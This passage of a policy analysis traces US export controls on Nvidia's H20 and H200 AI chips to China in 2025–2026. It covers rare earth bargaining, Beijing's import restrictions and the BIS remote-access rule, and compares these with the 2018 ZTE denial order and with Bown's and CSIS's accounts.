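CSIS describes how limits on AI chips became part of the trade talks in 2025. In April, after Trump announced very high tariffs, China began requiring licences to export several rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons makers need. In mid-May it stopped exporting them. Washington then imposed controls on chip design software and on ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no clear connection to security. Under a deal made in June, China would license rare earth exports, and the United States would lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China and that Washington had blocked earlier in the year.

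The control on design software lasted only a few weeks. CSIS says that Beijing responded by redirecting funding to Chinese software companies, and that its urgency did not fade when Washington lifted the control, but it gives no figures for the funding. Bown had suggested this effect for ZTE and Huawei. Here it is easier to attribute to the brief control, because there was no long-lasting ban on the same product.

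Later in 2025, after a summit with Xi, Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 his administration began reviewing applications individually, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Under the arrangement, the chips travel from TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them, to the United States, where the government collects a 25 percent tariff before they go on to China.

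Beijing then restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS in 2026, reports that in January Chinese customs officials told agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter, and that the government told technology companies to stop ordering them. It later let a few companies import some, while steering buyers towards Chinese chips.

As a result, the US approved far more chips than were delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes records, released by a House committee, of licences that BIS granted for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026. The records mark them "Approved, not shipped". AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in mid-July that there had been "minimal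 exports" of H200s so far. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences came in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Reuters reported, according to AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

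In the same week, BIS (2026) announced a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for chips used in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. It took effect on 19 November.

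In December 2020 Bown asked whether the United States would have done better to keep China "dependent" on American chips by selling it all but the most sophisticated ones while withholding the equipment and software it needed to make its own. The H200 policy resembles this idea, although the H200 is much closer to the frontier than Bown's wording implies. He also asked whether such a strategy could last, and so far the signs are discouraging. Chinese companies want more computing power, but their government has been willing to hold them back to reduce China's dependence.

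### How the AI chip decisions differ from ZTE

Bown wrote all of these works before the H20 and H200 decisions, so the comparison with ZTE is not his. In both cases Trump relaxed a control as part of his dealings with Xi, but the agency in charge behaved differently. In 2018 Trump overruled the Commerce Department a month after it had imposed and publicly defended the ban. In 2026 Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

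The legal difference matters more. The denial order penalized one company for breaking a settlement. It had an end date, and the government could replace it with a fine and closer supervision without changing its view of what China should be allowed to buy. The AI chip controls restrict a technology for a whole country. Alibaba did not have to break any rule to lose access to the H200, and it could not regain that access by paying a fine or replacing its board.

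The AI chip reversals are harder to defend as ordinary enforcement than the ZTE settlement. A government can reasonably accept $1 billion and a compliance team in place of a ban on a company that lied to it. It is much less clear why Chinese export licences for rare earths should change the danger of selling China an AI chip. If the H20 threatened national security in the spring of 2025, it still did in June, and if it didn't, the ban needed some other justification. The administration could make a serious argument that a shortage of rare earths also threatened national security and that it chose the smaller risk, but it would then be conceding that the control was negotiable.

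In 2018 Beijing asked for relief because ZTE could not operate without American parts. But in 2025 it used its own export controls to win concessions, and in 2026 it refused most of the chips Washington had approved for sale.

In May 2018 Trump publicly tied relief from the ZTE denial order to a trade deal, and two years later Bown criticised him for it, using the phrase "bargaining chips". The ZTE case contradicts CSIS's account of the 2025 bargaining as a break with the past. CSIS says export controls were historically "never treated as bargaining chips" and that governments adjusted them only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed.

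The ZTE order worked by stopping exports, and Trump offered to restart them. That would remain a problem for CSIS's claim even if CSIS replied that it meant only controls on technologies and that the order was a penalty. The claim is more accurate as a description of what officials said they were doing. In 2018 the Commerce Department insisted that the ZTE ban had nothing to do with trade, which suggests that the principle still mattered to the department when Trump set it aside.

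Presidents had softened punishments for export violations before 2018. When Congress demanded heavy American sanctions on Toshiba, the Reagan administration resisted, partly because the sanctions might hurt the company's American customers and suppliers. It also feared that allies would leave COCOM if the penalties were excessive. Reagan's officials were thus acting partly to protect the system of controls. What was new about ZTE was that Trump offered relief as part of a trade negotiation.
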